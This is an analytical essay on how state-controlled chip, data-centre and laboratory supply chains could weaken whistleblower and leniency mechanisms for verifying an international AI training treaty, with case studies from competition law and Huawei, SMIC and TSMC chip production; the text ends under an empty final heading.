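# State-controlled AI supply chains and who is left to report a treaty breach

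## What a secret training run needs, and why a treaty would want an informer

A state-controlled AI supply chain, or state stack, is a chain of chip, data-centre, power and laboratory organisations that one government owns or can direct from end to end. It matters mainly to people who study how countries might agree to limit the most powerful AI systems and check each other's compliance. Several of their proposals rely partly on insiders, because a government that trains a forbidden model in secret needs help from many people and companies, and one of them may talk. That may be less likely in a state stack, where every company may answer to the government that ordered the training.

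Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, while the model processes enormous quantities of text and other data. This takes a huge amount of simple arithmetic, usually measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the most powerful systems of 2024 each took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers use AI accelerators, chips built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. A covert run is secret training above a limit set by a treaty.

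### The links of the chain

A designer, such as Nvidia in the United States or Huawei in China, draws up an accelerator's circuits and sells the finished product. It knows how many accelerators it has sold and who first bought them. A foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China, manufactures chips designed by others. It prints the circuits on silicon to make the logic die, the part of the accelerator that does the calculating. The foundry knows its customer's name and how many wafers it has delivered, and many of its staff see each design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, cites an interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing who said that many people in the company would ordinarily learn of any change to a chip's mask, the stencil that carries its pattern, because software enforces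 several layers of approval and staff test the chips for anomalies.

The logic die is of little use for large models without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States have made most of the world's HBM. A memory maker can use the number of stacks a customer buys to estimate how many accelerators that customer is building. A packaging plant then joins the die and memory on one base, so its managers are the first people who can count complete accelerators.

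A data centre houses the accelerators, cools them and links them with a fast network so that thousands can work on one model. Its operator sees the machines arrive and how they are used, since a training run keeps them busy together for weeks. Baker and colleagues think that coarse measurements such as power draw may be enough to distinguish the development of a model from the everyday use of a finished one. Builders and equipment vendors know less, but they know the site exists. The electricity company sees a large customer with unusually steady demand. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server and the cooling is included, so a run on 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts. A run on 1,000 needs only 1.4 megawatts, and a utility could easily mistake that site for a factory.

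Software turns the researchers' model into instructions that the chips can execute and divides the work among them. A software vendor may learn of a big cluster through requests for support, although a laboratory that relies on freely available programs does not need to make any. The last link is the laboratory itself, whose staff choose the model's design, prepare the data, supervise the run and know how large it is. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names in the published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The companies compiled these lists by different rules, and the lists probably leave out supplier companies and the people who build and maintain data centres. They also don't show the smallest team that could do the work. The three companies were not hiding their projects, whereas a government hiding one could choose a smaller team and vet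 it carefully. AI systems that write code may shrink the team further.

Some participants in the chain therefore know more about a breach than others. A foundry or a memory maker can report that a country has more accelerators than it admits to, but it cannot see how they are used. Even that report requires knowing what the country has declared, so Baker and colleagues would let employees confidentially view some of their employer's claims. The chipmakers also finish their part months or years before a run begins. Baker and colleagues quote an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, and a government that had stockpiled accelerators before a treaty took effect could start a covert run without ordering more. In that case, only the laboratory and the data centre operator would necessarily know of the breach while it was happening.

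### What the proposed treaties would forbid

No treaty that limits AI training is in force as of early December 2026, and the United States and China have made only general commitments. They agreed in September to open a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 20 November President Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on their content or on when negotiations would start. The two leaders also reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks.

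The one signed convention elsewhere is the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024 and has a different purpose, to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications and by September 2026 had one, from the European Union, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have moved no faster. In November, governments extended the talks by two years without promising binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

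Researchers have proposed going much further. Wasil and colleagues say an agreement would have to detect unauthorised training, such as runs above a FLOP limit or without a licence, and unauthorised data centres, whose size, location or networking breaks the rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty along these lines from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (accelerators with the rated computing power of 16 H100s) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000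 in 2025.

An H100 is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If H100s achieve half that rate in practice, 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but take about four years to reach 10²⁴. The cap on unmonitored chips therefore makes the ban on large runs hard to evade in a garage or an office. A thousand H100s, however, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks.

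A thousand accelerators fit in one modest building, and a small, loyal staff could look after them, which is a problem for anyone who counts on informers. A government that wants a model near the frontier would need more. Baker and colleagues set their threshold for "large-scale" AI at thousands of high-end chips working for multiple months. Five thousand H100s running for three months would, on the same assumptions, perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit in the draft treaty. A government that hopes to gain more from a covert run needs more machines, power and people.

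Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If the trend held for four years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model that now takes about 80 times as much computation. Their draft therefore also restricts some research on algorithms, which is harder to check than the number of chips.

Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious work on new equipment. Programmes for whistleblowers, people who report their own employer's wrongdoing, need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues describe them as ready to implement. They are less sure that such programmes would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

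### Leniency, and what it assumes

Organisations can inform as well as individuals, and competition law encourages them to. A cartel is a group of companies that secretly fix prices or divide up customers, and most of the evidence against it is in the members' own files. Authorities in the United States and the European Union therefore offer leniency, meaning immunity or a reduced penalty, to a participant that reports a joint violation. The first to report gains most. In the United States only the first can escape prosecution under the programme, while in the European Union later ones may still get a smaller fine. When the US Justice Department broke up a worldwide vitamin cartel in 1999, the French company Rhône-Poulenc had come forward and received immunity, while Hoffmann-La Roche agreed to a fine of $500 million and BASF to one of $225 million. The offer also affects members that never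 report, because each knows that any other could report first. Every additional member increases that risk, so a secret shared by several organisations is unstable even if all of them would prefer to keep it.

A treaty could make the same offer. Suppose a private laboratory secretly trains a model on machines rented from a cloud company, using memory from a foreign firm that knew the purpose. Each would face sanctions if the run came to light. If the treaty promised immunity to the first to report, each would have to consider how soon one of the others might defect, meaning break ranks and report the violation. The offer could work even if the treaty authorities suspected nothing beforehand, because it relies on the participants' suspicion of one another.

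If one government controls the laboratory, the data centre and the memory factory, the laboratory gains nothing by reporting before the data centre does, because the same officials decide for both and the penalty falls on the state they serve. A manager who reported anyway would face punishment at home, where immunity granted abroad would offer little protection. Leniency works when each party fears that another will report first, and that requires at least one independent party, meaning an organisation that knows of the breach, bears its own penalty for it, and can report without being punished by the state that ordered it. Separate company names are not enough to show independence, and competition lawyers already have tests for deciding when several companies act as one.

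The literature on verification touches on this problem but does not quite isolate it. Wasil and colleagues list ways to defeat each of their methods, including secrecy and a small organisation against whistleblowers, and local chip manufacture against the study of customs records. A state-controlled supply chain can combine all of these. Scher and colleagues count covert state-backed projects inside member countries among the dangers to the treaty they propose. They believe that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but that this could change as governments grasp what is at stake. They give no evidence for this belief, and it is hard to imagine what good evidence an outsider could have.

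A state-controlled supply chain can be a problem for a treaty even if it is incomplete, but a mostly national chain may still include potential informers. One foreign supplier that still delivers a necessary part, and knows what the part is for, could be enough to make the state fear exposure again. Which suppliers remain, and what they know, has to be established for each link in the chain.

### Three degrees of state control

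Governments control companies in different ways, and the differences affect who might report a treaty breach. Some companies are state-owned, such as State Grid Corporation of China, which delivers electricity across most of the country. It has a company's accounts and managers, but the central government owns it.

A state-directed organisation is privately owned but in practice must follow the government's instructions. Huawei, which says its employees own it, is the usual example, though a disputed one. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, but Huawei has denied that the law could make it spy for Beijing. Private ownership does not guarantee independence in other countries either. The US Defense Production Act allows the president to make private firms put government orders ahead of their other business, although firms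 there can go to court.

A state-run organisation is one that the government operates itself. For example, the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, runs its own data centre in Utah without a commercial operator.

Who has something to lose depends on the degree of state control. Private shareholders in a state-directed company can lose money if foreign governments impose sanctions, and the company may have foreign customers it wants to keep. A state-owned company may have foreign lenders, or minority shareholders if the government has sold part of it. A state-run data centre has no investors, and anyone inside it who wanted to report a covert run would have to do so alone, as an employee.

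## When many organisations act as one

When a prosecutor accuses companies in the same group of fixing prices together, a court has to decide whether they count as one company or several, because a company cannot form a cartel with itself. Competition lawyers treat several legal entities as a single economic unit if one centre decides for all of them. In the European Union, an application for immunity under the leniency rules covers the whole unit, so a subsidiary gains nothing by applying before its parent does.

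### Copperweld and American Needle

The leading American case involved two makers of steel tubing. In 1972 Copperweld bought Regal Tube, then an internal division of the conglomerate Lear Siegler, and made it a separate company that it wholly owned. When a former Regal manager set up a competitor, Independence Tube, Copperweld wrote letters to discourage other firms from dealing with it, and one supplier cancelled Independence's order for a tube mill. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement needs at least two parties. Independence argued that Copperweld and Regal had conspired with each other, and a jury agreed.

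In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a verdict that Copperweld had conspired with its subsidiary Regal. The appeal judges had upheld the verdict because they saw enough separation between the two firms to treat them as two actors. The Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary are incapable of conspiring with each other. It found no meaningful difference between Regal's work as a division of Lear Siegler, its previous owner, and its later work as a Copperweld subsidiary, and thought that liability should not depend on the legal form an owner chooses. The ruling covered only wholly owned subsidiaries, and lower courts have had to work out how much ownership short of 100% is enough.

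The teams of the National Football League had licensed their logos through a joint company since 1963. In 2000 they voted to let that company grant exclusive licences, and it gave Reebok the one for headwear. American Needle, a hat maker that lost its own licence as a result, sued. The league argued that the teams acted as one business when they licensed logos. In *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that defence because each team had its own owner and its own profits and could have competed with the others to sell licences. Lindsay (2019), in *American Needle Ten Years Later*, points out that this was the converse of the earlier cases but that the court applied the same test, which is whether the agreement joins "independent centers of decisionmaking".

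A state-controlled supply chain could resemble either case. If one ministry can overrule the managers of the laboratory, the data centre and the foundry, their separate names matter as little as Regal's did. But a private laboratory or a foreign memory maker that joins a government's project may still have its own owners and interests, as the football teams did.

### The European Commission and China's nuclear companies

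Copperweld's owner was a company. A European case raised the question of whether a government can be the deciding centre. EDF, the French electricity company, and China General Nuclear Power Corporation (CGN) planned three nuclear power stations in England, at Hinkley Point, Sizewell and Bradwell. The Chinese central government held 90% of CGN through SASAC, the body that supervises its state-owned firms, and Guangdong province held the rest. The European Commission could review the deal only if each partner had a turnover above €250 million in Europe. CGN fell short on its own, so the Commission had jurisdiction only if CGN formed one unit with other companies under SASAC.

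In *Case M.7850* (2016), the European Commission applied two criteria from its earlier decisions. A state-owned firm counts as separate if it decides its own strategy, business plan and budget, and if the state cannot coordinate the firm's commercial conduct with that of other state firms, either by ordering the coordination or by making it easier.

EDF and CGN had a respectable case on paper. China's 2008 law on state assets calls for government to be separate from enterprise and forbids interference in a firm's legitimate business. SASAC had chosen seven of CGN's nine directors, but the companies said SASAC could remove them only for misconduct. CGN shared no directors with SASAC, and its internal rules barred it from passing confidential information to other state firms.

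The Commission gave more weight to SASAC's powers under the same law to appoint and remove senior managers, assess them every year, and decide their rewards and punishments. Under separate rules of 2003, firms must also send SASAC their annual investment plans and report any project they add later. As evidence of coordination, the Commission cited the China Nuclear Industry Alliance, which CGN formed in 2014 with its domestic rival China National Nuclear Corporation and others. According to the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, the government directed the firms to create it, partly to stop them competing harmfully for exports. In 2015 the two rivals also agreed to set up a joint venture to develop and sell a reactor they had designed together. The Commission concluded that CGN and the other central state firms in the energy industry did not decide independently of SASAC, so it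 added up their turnovers. The turnover of ChemChina, a chemical group with several oil refineries, was enough to pass the threshold. The Commission then cleared the deal.

The Commission limited its conclusion to the energy industry, which Chinese law places among the sectors vital to the economy and state security, and reached no definite view on other industries. It did not decide whether firms under provincial authorities belong to the same unit, because the central firms already met the threshold. In an AI supply chain, the reasoning would apply most directly to power generators, while a foundry or a cloud company would need a separate analysis.

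The Commission also had a reason to reach this result, because it would have lost jurisdiction if it had found CGN independent, as the Chinese law firm Global Law Office (2020) explains. It had examined the same question in five earlier acquisitions by Chinese state firms but had not needed a final answer, as Angela Zhang (2012) describes in *The Single-Entity Theory*. Zhang later objected that the ruling contradicts the Commission's treatment of European state-owned firms, according to HKU Law's *Angela Zhang on The Antitrust Paradox of China, Inc* (2018). Fountoukakos and Puech-Baron, in *Chinese SOEs and protectionism in merger control*, think the remaining gaps let the Commission stay flexible in future cases.

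These objections carry weight in merger law, where a power that SASAC seldom uses may not affect competition much. They matter less for a treaty, because a government planning a covert run only has to be able to direct its companies on that one occasion and keep them quiet afterwards, even if it does not manage them from day to day.

Ownership may also be a poor guide to that ability. *Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2014) argues that the Chinese state has less control over the firms it owns, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. A paper posted by Competition Policy International proposes that regulators count all state firms, and all private firms with a Communist Party cell, as one group. Most large Chinese companies have such a cell, so few of them would count as independent. The rule suits a cautious regulator, but the existence of a cell does not show that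 it makes any of the company's decisions.

### The state insurer that confessed

Chinese state firms do sometimes report one another. Starting in 2009, the insurance association in the coastal province of Zhejiang held meetings at which member companies agreed on maximum discounts for car insurance and on commissions for sales agents. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency that then enforced the law against price-fixing, investigated all 32 insurers in the province and found that 23 had taken part. It signed the penalty decisions in December 2013 and announced the penalties, which totalled about 110 million yuan ($18 million), in September 2014.

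The People's Insurance Company of China (PICC), whose controlling shareholder is the finance ministry, paid no fine for fixing car-insurance prices. According to Modrall and Hu, in *NDRC's Recent Cartel Decisions Shed Further Light on Chinese Leniency Policy*, it was the first company to admit the price-fixing and provide important evidence. China Life, another state insurer, came second and had its fine reduced by 90%. Ping An came third and received a 45% reduction. Shine's *Car insurers fined for price fixing* puts Ping An's fine at 15.99 million yuan, down from about 29 million without the reduction. Companies that offered nothing useful paid the full rate of 1% of their car-insurance sales, which was 20.7 million yuan for China Pacific.

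This case offers only limited support for a treaty that relies on leniency. Two companies under the same government did break ranks with the other participants, but a covert run would reverse the circumstances in which they did so. A trade association had organised the cartel without orders from the central government, which wanted confessions and was offering immunity through one of its own agencies. The NDRC had also begun investigating, after a tip from whistleblowers, before PICC came forward, so PICC could no longer count on secrecy. Modrall and Hu say that PICC was not itself a whistleblower.

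Some parts of the state may not have welcomed the case. Liu (2014), in *于无声处，解读价格垄断协议查处*, a Chinese essay on the enforcement of price-fixing law, quotes an official log in which a vice-chairman of the insurance regulator visited the NDRC in November 2013 to discuss the matter again. The log does not record what was said. Liu finished the essay a week before the NDRC announced the fines, and he listed the case among those that industry regulators had kept from being fully investigated or published. If the regulator was trying to shield the insurers, PICC still had another powerful agency to protect it. A company that reported its own government's covert run to a foreign inspector would have no such protection at home.

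The NDRC's other large case that summer offers a better model for a treaty informer. Twelve Japanese makers of car parts and bearings had fixed prices for a decade, largely at meetings in Japan. Hitachi and the bearing maker Nachi-Fujikoshi received immunity for reporting first, and the other ten companies paid 1.24 billion yuan. Liu relays a trade-press report that Japanese suppliers had approached the NDRC through Chinese lawyers in late 2013, and that its officials were surprised to learn that the United States had already punished such firms. If so, foreign companies told a government about a violation that it had not noticed. Their own government had no reason to punish them for reporting it, since Japan's competition authority had already fined members of both cartels. The companies also had little left to hide, so their confession was easier than the kind a treaty would need.

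### Three tests of an independent party

Competition law provides a good test of who decides, but PICC's confession shows that a treaty would need more than that test. An organisation that knows of a breach can serve as an independent party if it passes three tests.

First, the managers must be able to report the run or refuse to take part in it without the approval of the government that ordered it. Who can appoint and dismiss them is better evidence of this independence than the company's name or articles of association, as the Commission saw in CGN's case.

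Immunity is also worth very little to a company if sanctions fall on the country as a whole or if the government repays its losses. State ownership alone does not mean a company is protected from penalties. A fine on PICC would mostly have moved money within the state, but its property insurance arm also had private shareholders in Hong Kong and managers who would have had to explain a loss.

The third test is exposure to retaliation. The government that ordered the breach can arrest a domestic company's managers, withdraw its licences or stop buying from it. It cannot arrest a foreign supplier's managers if they stay abroad, but it can close the supplier's local factory or cancel its contracts, so a foreign company that earns much of its income in the country may pass this test only partly. Hitachi passed all three tests when it reported to the NDRC. PICC did well enough in Zhejiang because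 the state wanted its confession, but it would fail the third test, and probably the first, in a breach ordered by Beijing.

### How much one informer is worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of independent parties. Let *d* be the chance that a breach comes to light without any report, for example through satellite images. Let *q* be the chance that any one independent party reports it, and *m* the number of such parties. The breach stays secret only if outside detection fails and every party keeps quiet, so the chance of detection is

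1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*)^*m*

The numbers here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. If *d* and *q* are both 0.1, a government with no independent party in its supply chain faces a 10% chance of detection. One independent party raises this to 19%, and five raise it to 47%. If the supply chain consists of ten companies that all answer to one ministry, *m* is still zero and the chance stays at 10%.

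The step from none to one can be enough to change a government's mind. Suppose the harm to it from exposure would be five times the benefit of a successful secret run. The run is then worth the risk only if the chance of detection is below one in six, so a rise from 10% to 19% would deter the government. How likely each informer is to report matters as much as the number of informers. If each were only 1% likely to report, it would take about 52 of them to match the chance of detection from five who are each 10% likely.

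Whether a particular company reports depends on what it stands to gain. It will report if

amnesty − retaliation > gain from silence − expected penalty

Amnesty here means everything the company keeps or receives by reporting first, such as its foreign customers or a reward. Suppose this is worth 10 units, the secret contract is worth 30, and the penalty if someone else exposes the breach is 100. With four other independent parties and the same chances as before, there is a 41% chance that the breach is exposed by other means, so the expected penalty is 41. Staying silent is therefore worth 30 − 41, or −11, compared with 10 for reporting, so the company reports. The table shows how a government could reverse that choice.

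| Invented case | Value of reporting | Value of silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four other independent parties, no interference | 10 | −11 | Reports |
| The state repays 80% of any penalty | 10 | 22 | Stays silent |
| The state would retaliate at a cost of 50 | −40 | −11 | Stays silent |
| No other independent party | 10 | 20 | Stays silent |

The government could keep this company quiet with less than the table assumes. Either a promise to repay a little over half the penalty or retaliation worth more than 21 units would be enough. To counter retaliation of 50 units, the treaty's members would have to raise the value of amnesty from 10 to about 39, or the penalty from 100 to about 171. Money might compensate a foreign supplier for losing its Chinese sales. It is harder to see what would compensate managers who live in the country and expect prison.

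The last row of the table matters most for a state stack. Even without compensation or retaliation, a lone company stays silent because no other company could report first. In this example, a company with four possible rivals should report if it thinks each is more than about 3% likely to do so. With only one rival, the threshold is about 11%. If every company expects the others to stay silent, each does best to stay silent too, but a small doubt can start a race to report.

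The formula for detection is also weakest here, because it treats each party's report as independent of the others. In practice the same events would influence them all. A wave of arrests could frighten every supplier at once, and a change of government abroad might encourage all of them to talk. Take five parties that are each 10% likely to report on average. If each has a 20% chance of reporting in half of all possible situations and no chance in the other half, detection falls from 47% to 40%. If they all report together one time in ten and otherwise all stay silent, it falls to 19%, the same as for a single party. Shared influences always lower the figure if the average stays the same, because once one party has reported, further reports add nothing. The race for amnesty can have the opposite effect by raising the average, since the others are more likely to talk when one company is nervous.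 A treaty body should therefore prefer suppliers in different countries, with different customers and governments, to the same number in one place.

### Whether China acts as one

The calculation treats everyone under one government as a single silent party, and many political scientists would object that China's government has never been so united. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg traced energy decisions, including those on offshore oil and the Three Gorges dam, and found that authority below the top leaders was fragmented. Ministries and provinces often had the same rank, so neither could order the other, and large projects moved forward only after long bargaining. Andrew Mertha argued in 2009 that the process had since opened further, and that journalists, activists and officials from outside the usual agencies were using gaps in authority to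 influence decisions about dams.

The enforcement of competition law is a recent example. Three agencies fought to become the sole enforcer of China's Anti-Monopoly Law, which helped to delay the law for years (Zheng 2023). The law passed in 2007 without naming an enforcer, and the government later split the work among all three. Provinces and cities did not always follow the centre either. Liu lists local enforcers that the NDRC could not get to act. In 2011, for instance, the NDRC asked Shandong province to watch the garlic market more closely, and in May 2012 the price in the province's main garlic county doubled within ten days. Liu also thinks local state firms received light penalties. Lao Feng Xiang, a Shanghai jeweller in which a district government held 42%, had been expected to pay at least 250 million yuan for fixing gold prices. It paid 3.23 million, and its shares rose more than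 6% the next day.

Rivalry of this kind gives officials a motive to expose one another. A ministry that lost funding to a secret laboratory might be glad to see the project fail. But it would most naturally complain to the leadership in Beijing, which would already know about the run if it had ordered it. If the ministry went to a foreign inspector instead, the leadership could dismiss or imprison everyone involved. A fragmented government may therefore have several centres of decision and still fail the test of retaliation.

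Fragmentation helps a treaty more if the leadership did not order the breach. Suppose a province or a large company started a forbidden training run on its own to get ahead of competitors. Beijing might then want confessions as much as the NDRC did in Zhejiang, and other state firms could report the run safely. A treaty could encourage disclosure by reducing the penalty for a government that reports a breach by its own subordinates. But a government that had ordered a run itself could blame a province once it expected to be caught.

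The central government can also overrule its subordinates when it cares enough. Zheng takes the early division of competition enforcement among three competing offices as a sign that it was not a high priority. In 2018, the government merged those offices into one during a wide reorganisation under Xi Jinping. That same year, after Beijing had set targets for local authorities, China cut its steel capacity by 35 million tons and its coal capacity by 270 million. Bargaining seems to slow ordinary policy far more than the few projects that top leaders treat as urgent.

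In a covert run, many organisations would probably act as one. China has organised a secret weapons project in this way before. In 1962, when work on the atomic bomb was spread across many ministries, the leadership set up a special commission of Premier Zhou Enlai, who led it, seven vice-premiers and seven ministers. It could demand people and materials from any part of the government, and China tested its first bomb less than two years later.

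## Logic chips: Huawei, SMIC and the dies made by TSMC

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's accelerators. Huawei's HiSilicon unit designs their logic dies, which TSMC manufactured until 2020. The US government then barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, which it could do because TSMC's factories in Taiwan use American technology. Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest foundry, so the dies can now be both designed and manufactured in China.

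### Who owns and directs the two companies

Huawei has no outside shareholders. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds less than 1%, and a trade union committee holds the rest on behalf of employees, whose "virtual shares" entitle them to part of the profits. The American academics Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued in 2019 that this is not employee ownership in any ordinary sense. Chinese trade unions answer to a national federation under the Communist Party, so Huawei might in effect belong to the state. Huawei replied that the union is only a legal vehicle and that shareholding employees elect the representatives who choose the board.

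For a treaty, who legally owns Huawei matters less than who can give it instructions. According to *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an essay in *American Affairs*, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang and the NDRC, which fined the Zhejiang insurers, have built China's chip policy around Huawei with Xi Jinping's support. Roughly two thousand companies work in Huawei's network. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend AI chip ecosystem scales up* reports that Huawei's investment arm, Hubble, has backed more than 60 chip companies, often with stakes of only a few per cent.

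SMIC's shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai, and it left the New York exchange in 2019. Its largest shareholder, a state-owned telecoms group, held about 14% at the end of 2024. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state fund known as the Big Fund, had a smaller stake. SMIC says that no shareholder controls it. The state has more influence over the Shanghai subsidiary that makes SMIC's most advanced chips. SMIC's share of that subsidiary fell to 38.5% after a fundraising in 2020, when the Big Fund and a Shanghai city fund held the rest. The Big Fund's third phase has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) to invest across the industry.

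*Innovation under Pressure* also describes pressure on SMIC to make Huawei's most advanced designs by running its foreign machines beyond their intended limits, often with poor results. A foundry with a free choice might well have declined. SMIC does have some room to bargain, since it has reserved a limited part of its capacity for Huawei's Chinese competitors. The industry ministry, which oversees the Big Fund, also thinks that Huawei has too much influence. But these disputes over money and factory time give little reason to think that SMIC could refuse an order that the top leadership considered urgent. Huawei owes its position to the same leaders and is no more likely to refuse, so both companies probably fail the first test of an independent party.

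SMIC does better than Huawei on the second test, a separate penalty, because its private shareholders would lose money if new sanctions hurt it. But it has less left to lose than most companies. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2019 and added SMIC in December 2020. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that Chinese customers provided 90.8% of SMIC's record $3.19 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and American customers 7.8%, or about $250 million. Removal from the blacklist would probably be worth more to SMIC than keeping those American sales, and a treaty could offer removal as part of an amnesty.

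The risk of retaliation makes such an offer hard to accept. Both companies have their headquarters, most of their factories and nearly all their managers in China, so they clearly fail the third test. In 2024 the Chinese semiconductor association advised its members to be careful when talking to foreigners about the industry. SMIC could also report only on the wafers it had made. Huawei is building its own chip factories in Shenzhen, and if they succeed it could move most of its advanced production there. One company would then know both how many dies its designs called for and how many it had made.

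### What SMIC can make

Foundries name their processes in nanometres, but the names no longer match any single measurement, so the number of transistors per square millimetre is a better way to compare them. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, belongs to the 7-nanometre class. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 and found about the same density as TSMC's older N6 process. Tom's Hardware gives their figures as 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. N3P, the TSMC process used for Nvidia's 2026 accelerators, reaches about 224 million.

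SMIC gets this far without EUV lithography by exposing the same layer several times, which adds steps and cost. Its phone processors also use more power than competing ones made on newer TSMC processes. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds N+3 still well behind the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. The confirmation that SMIC had made the chip was useful because *Innovation under Pressure* had reported rumours in China that any real 5-nanometre chips were secretly coming from TSMC through intermediaries.

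An AI accelerator is harder to make than a phone processor because its dies are larger. If fatal defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies that escape them, called the yield, is

yield = e^(−*nA*)

where *A* is the area of the die and *n* the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, works through an example based on a Huawei phone die of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these dies worked, only 12% of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and sells the analysis, drew a blunt conclusion from the same problem. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged N+3 unsuitable for large AI chips because too few would work.

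Huawei seems to have responded to low yields by making its dies smaller. Its 2025 processor, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950, its main product for 2026, has two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the smaller die would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%, so each wafer would provide roughly twice as much working silicon. The example's 70% starting yield is an assumption, and SMIC does not publish the real figure.

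Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 total is equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. TSMC made the vast majority of the dies in the earlier 910B and 910C, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported by TechPowerUp. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 430,000 more 910Cs, built with stockpiled parts, and 1.07 million 950s. If SMIC makes all the dies for the 950, Chinese foundries will have supplied the dies for about 70% of the year's processors.

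Memory now limits Huawei's output more than logic dies do. *Innovation under Pressure* puts SMIC's potential advanced capacity at about 70,000 wafers a month and cites an example from the analyst TP Huang in which 100,000 wafers with 30 good dies each yield 3 million AI dies. That would be enough for 1.5 million processors with two dies each. SMIC could make those wafers in about six weeks if it made nothing else, but it also has to make phone processors and chips for Huawei's competitors.

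Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's, but it is much more than a covert training run would need. Five thousand H100s could exceed the draft treaty's limit twenty times over in three months, and their combined computing power equals about 0.6% of what Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. Nobody at SMIC could tell the dies meant for such a run from the rest.

### The dies from Taiwan

TSMC had finished the design work for an earlier Ascend processor, the 910, before 2019, and it says it has supplied nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020. The next version, the 910B, appeared in servers as early as 2022, and the Chinese internet company Baidu ordered more than a thousand in 2023. In 2024 TechInsights opened a 910B and found a die that TSMC had made.

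The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies of this design and that most had probably gone to Huawei, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2025). Epoch AI thinks Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo in 2024. It calls Sophgo a shell company, although Sophgo also designs its own AI chips. Sophgo, which has ties to the cryptocurrency-equipment maker Bitmain, said on its website that it had never done business with Huawei and had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove it, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 US rules took effect.

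TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024. In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to any customer in China, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List. In October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C. TSMC replied that these were the same type of die TechInsights had analysed a year earlier and that TSMC had since halted production. If so, the discovery showed how long Huawei could keep using its stockpile and was not evidence of a new leak.

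The Commerce Department opened an investigation, and two people familiar with it told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, so that figure fits Epoch AI's estimate of $500 million in sales. The department had taken no public action against TSMC by then. Notebookcheck wrote later that year that TSMC had already paid a $1 billion fine, but it seems to have mistaken a possible penalty for one already imposed.

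### Who reported first

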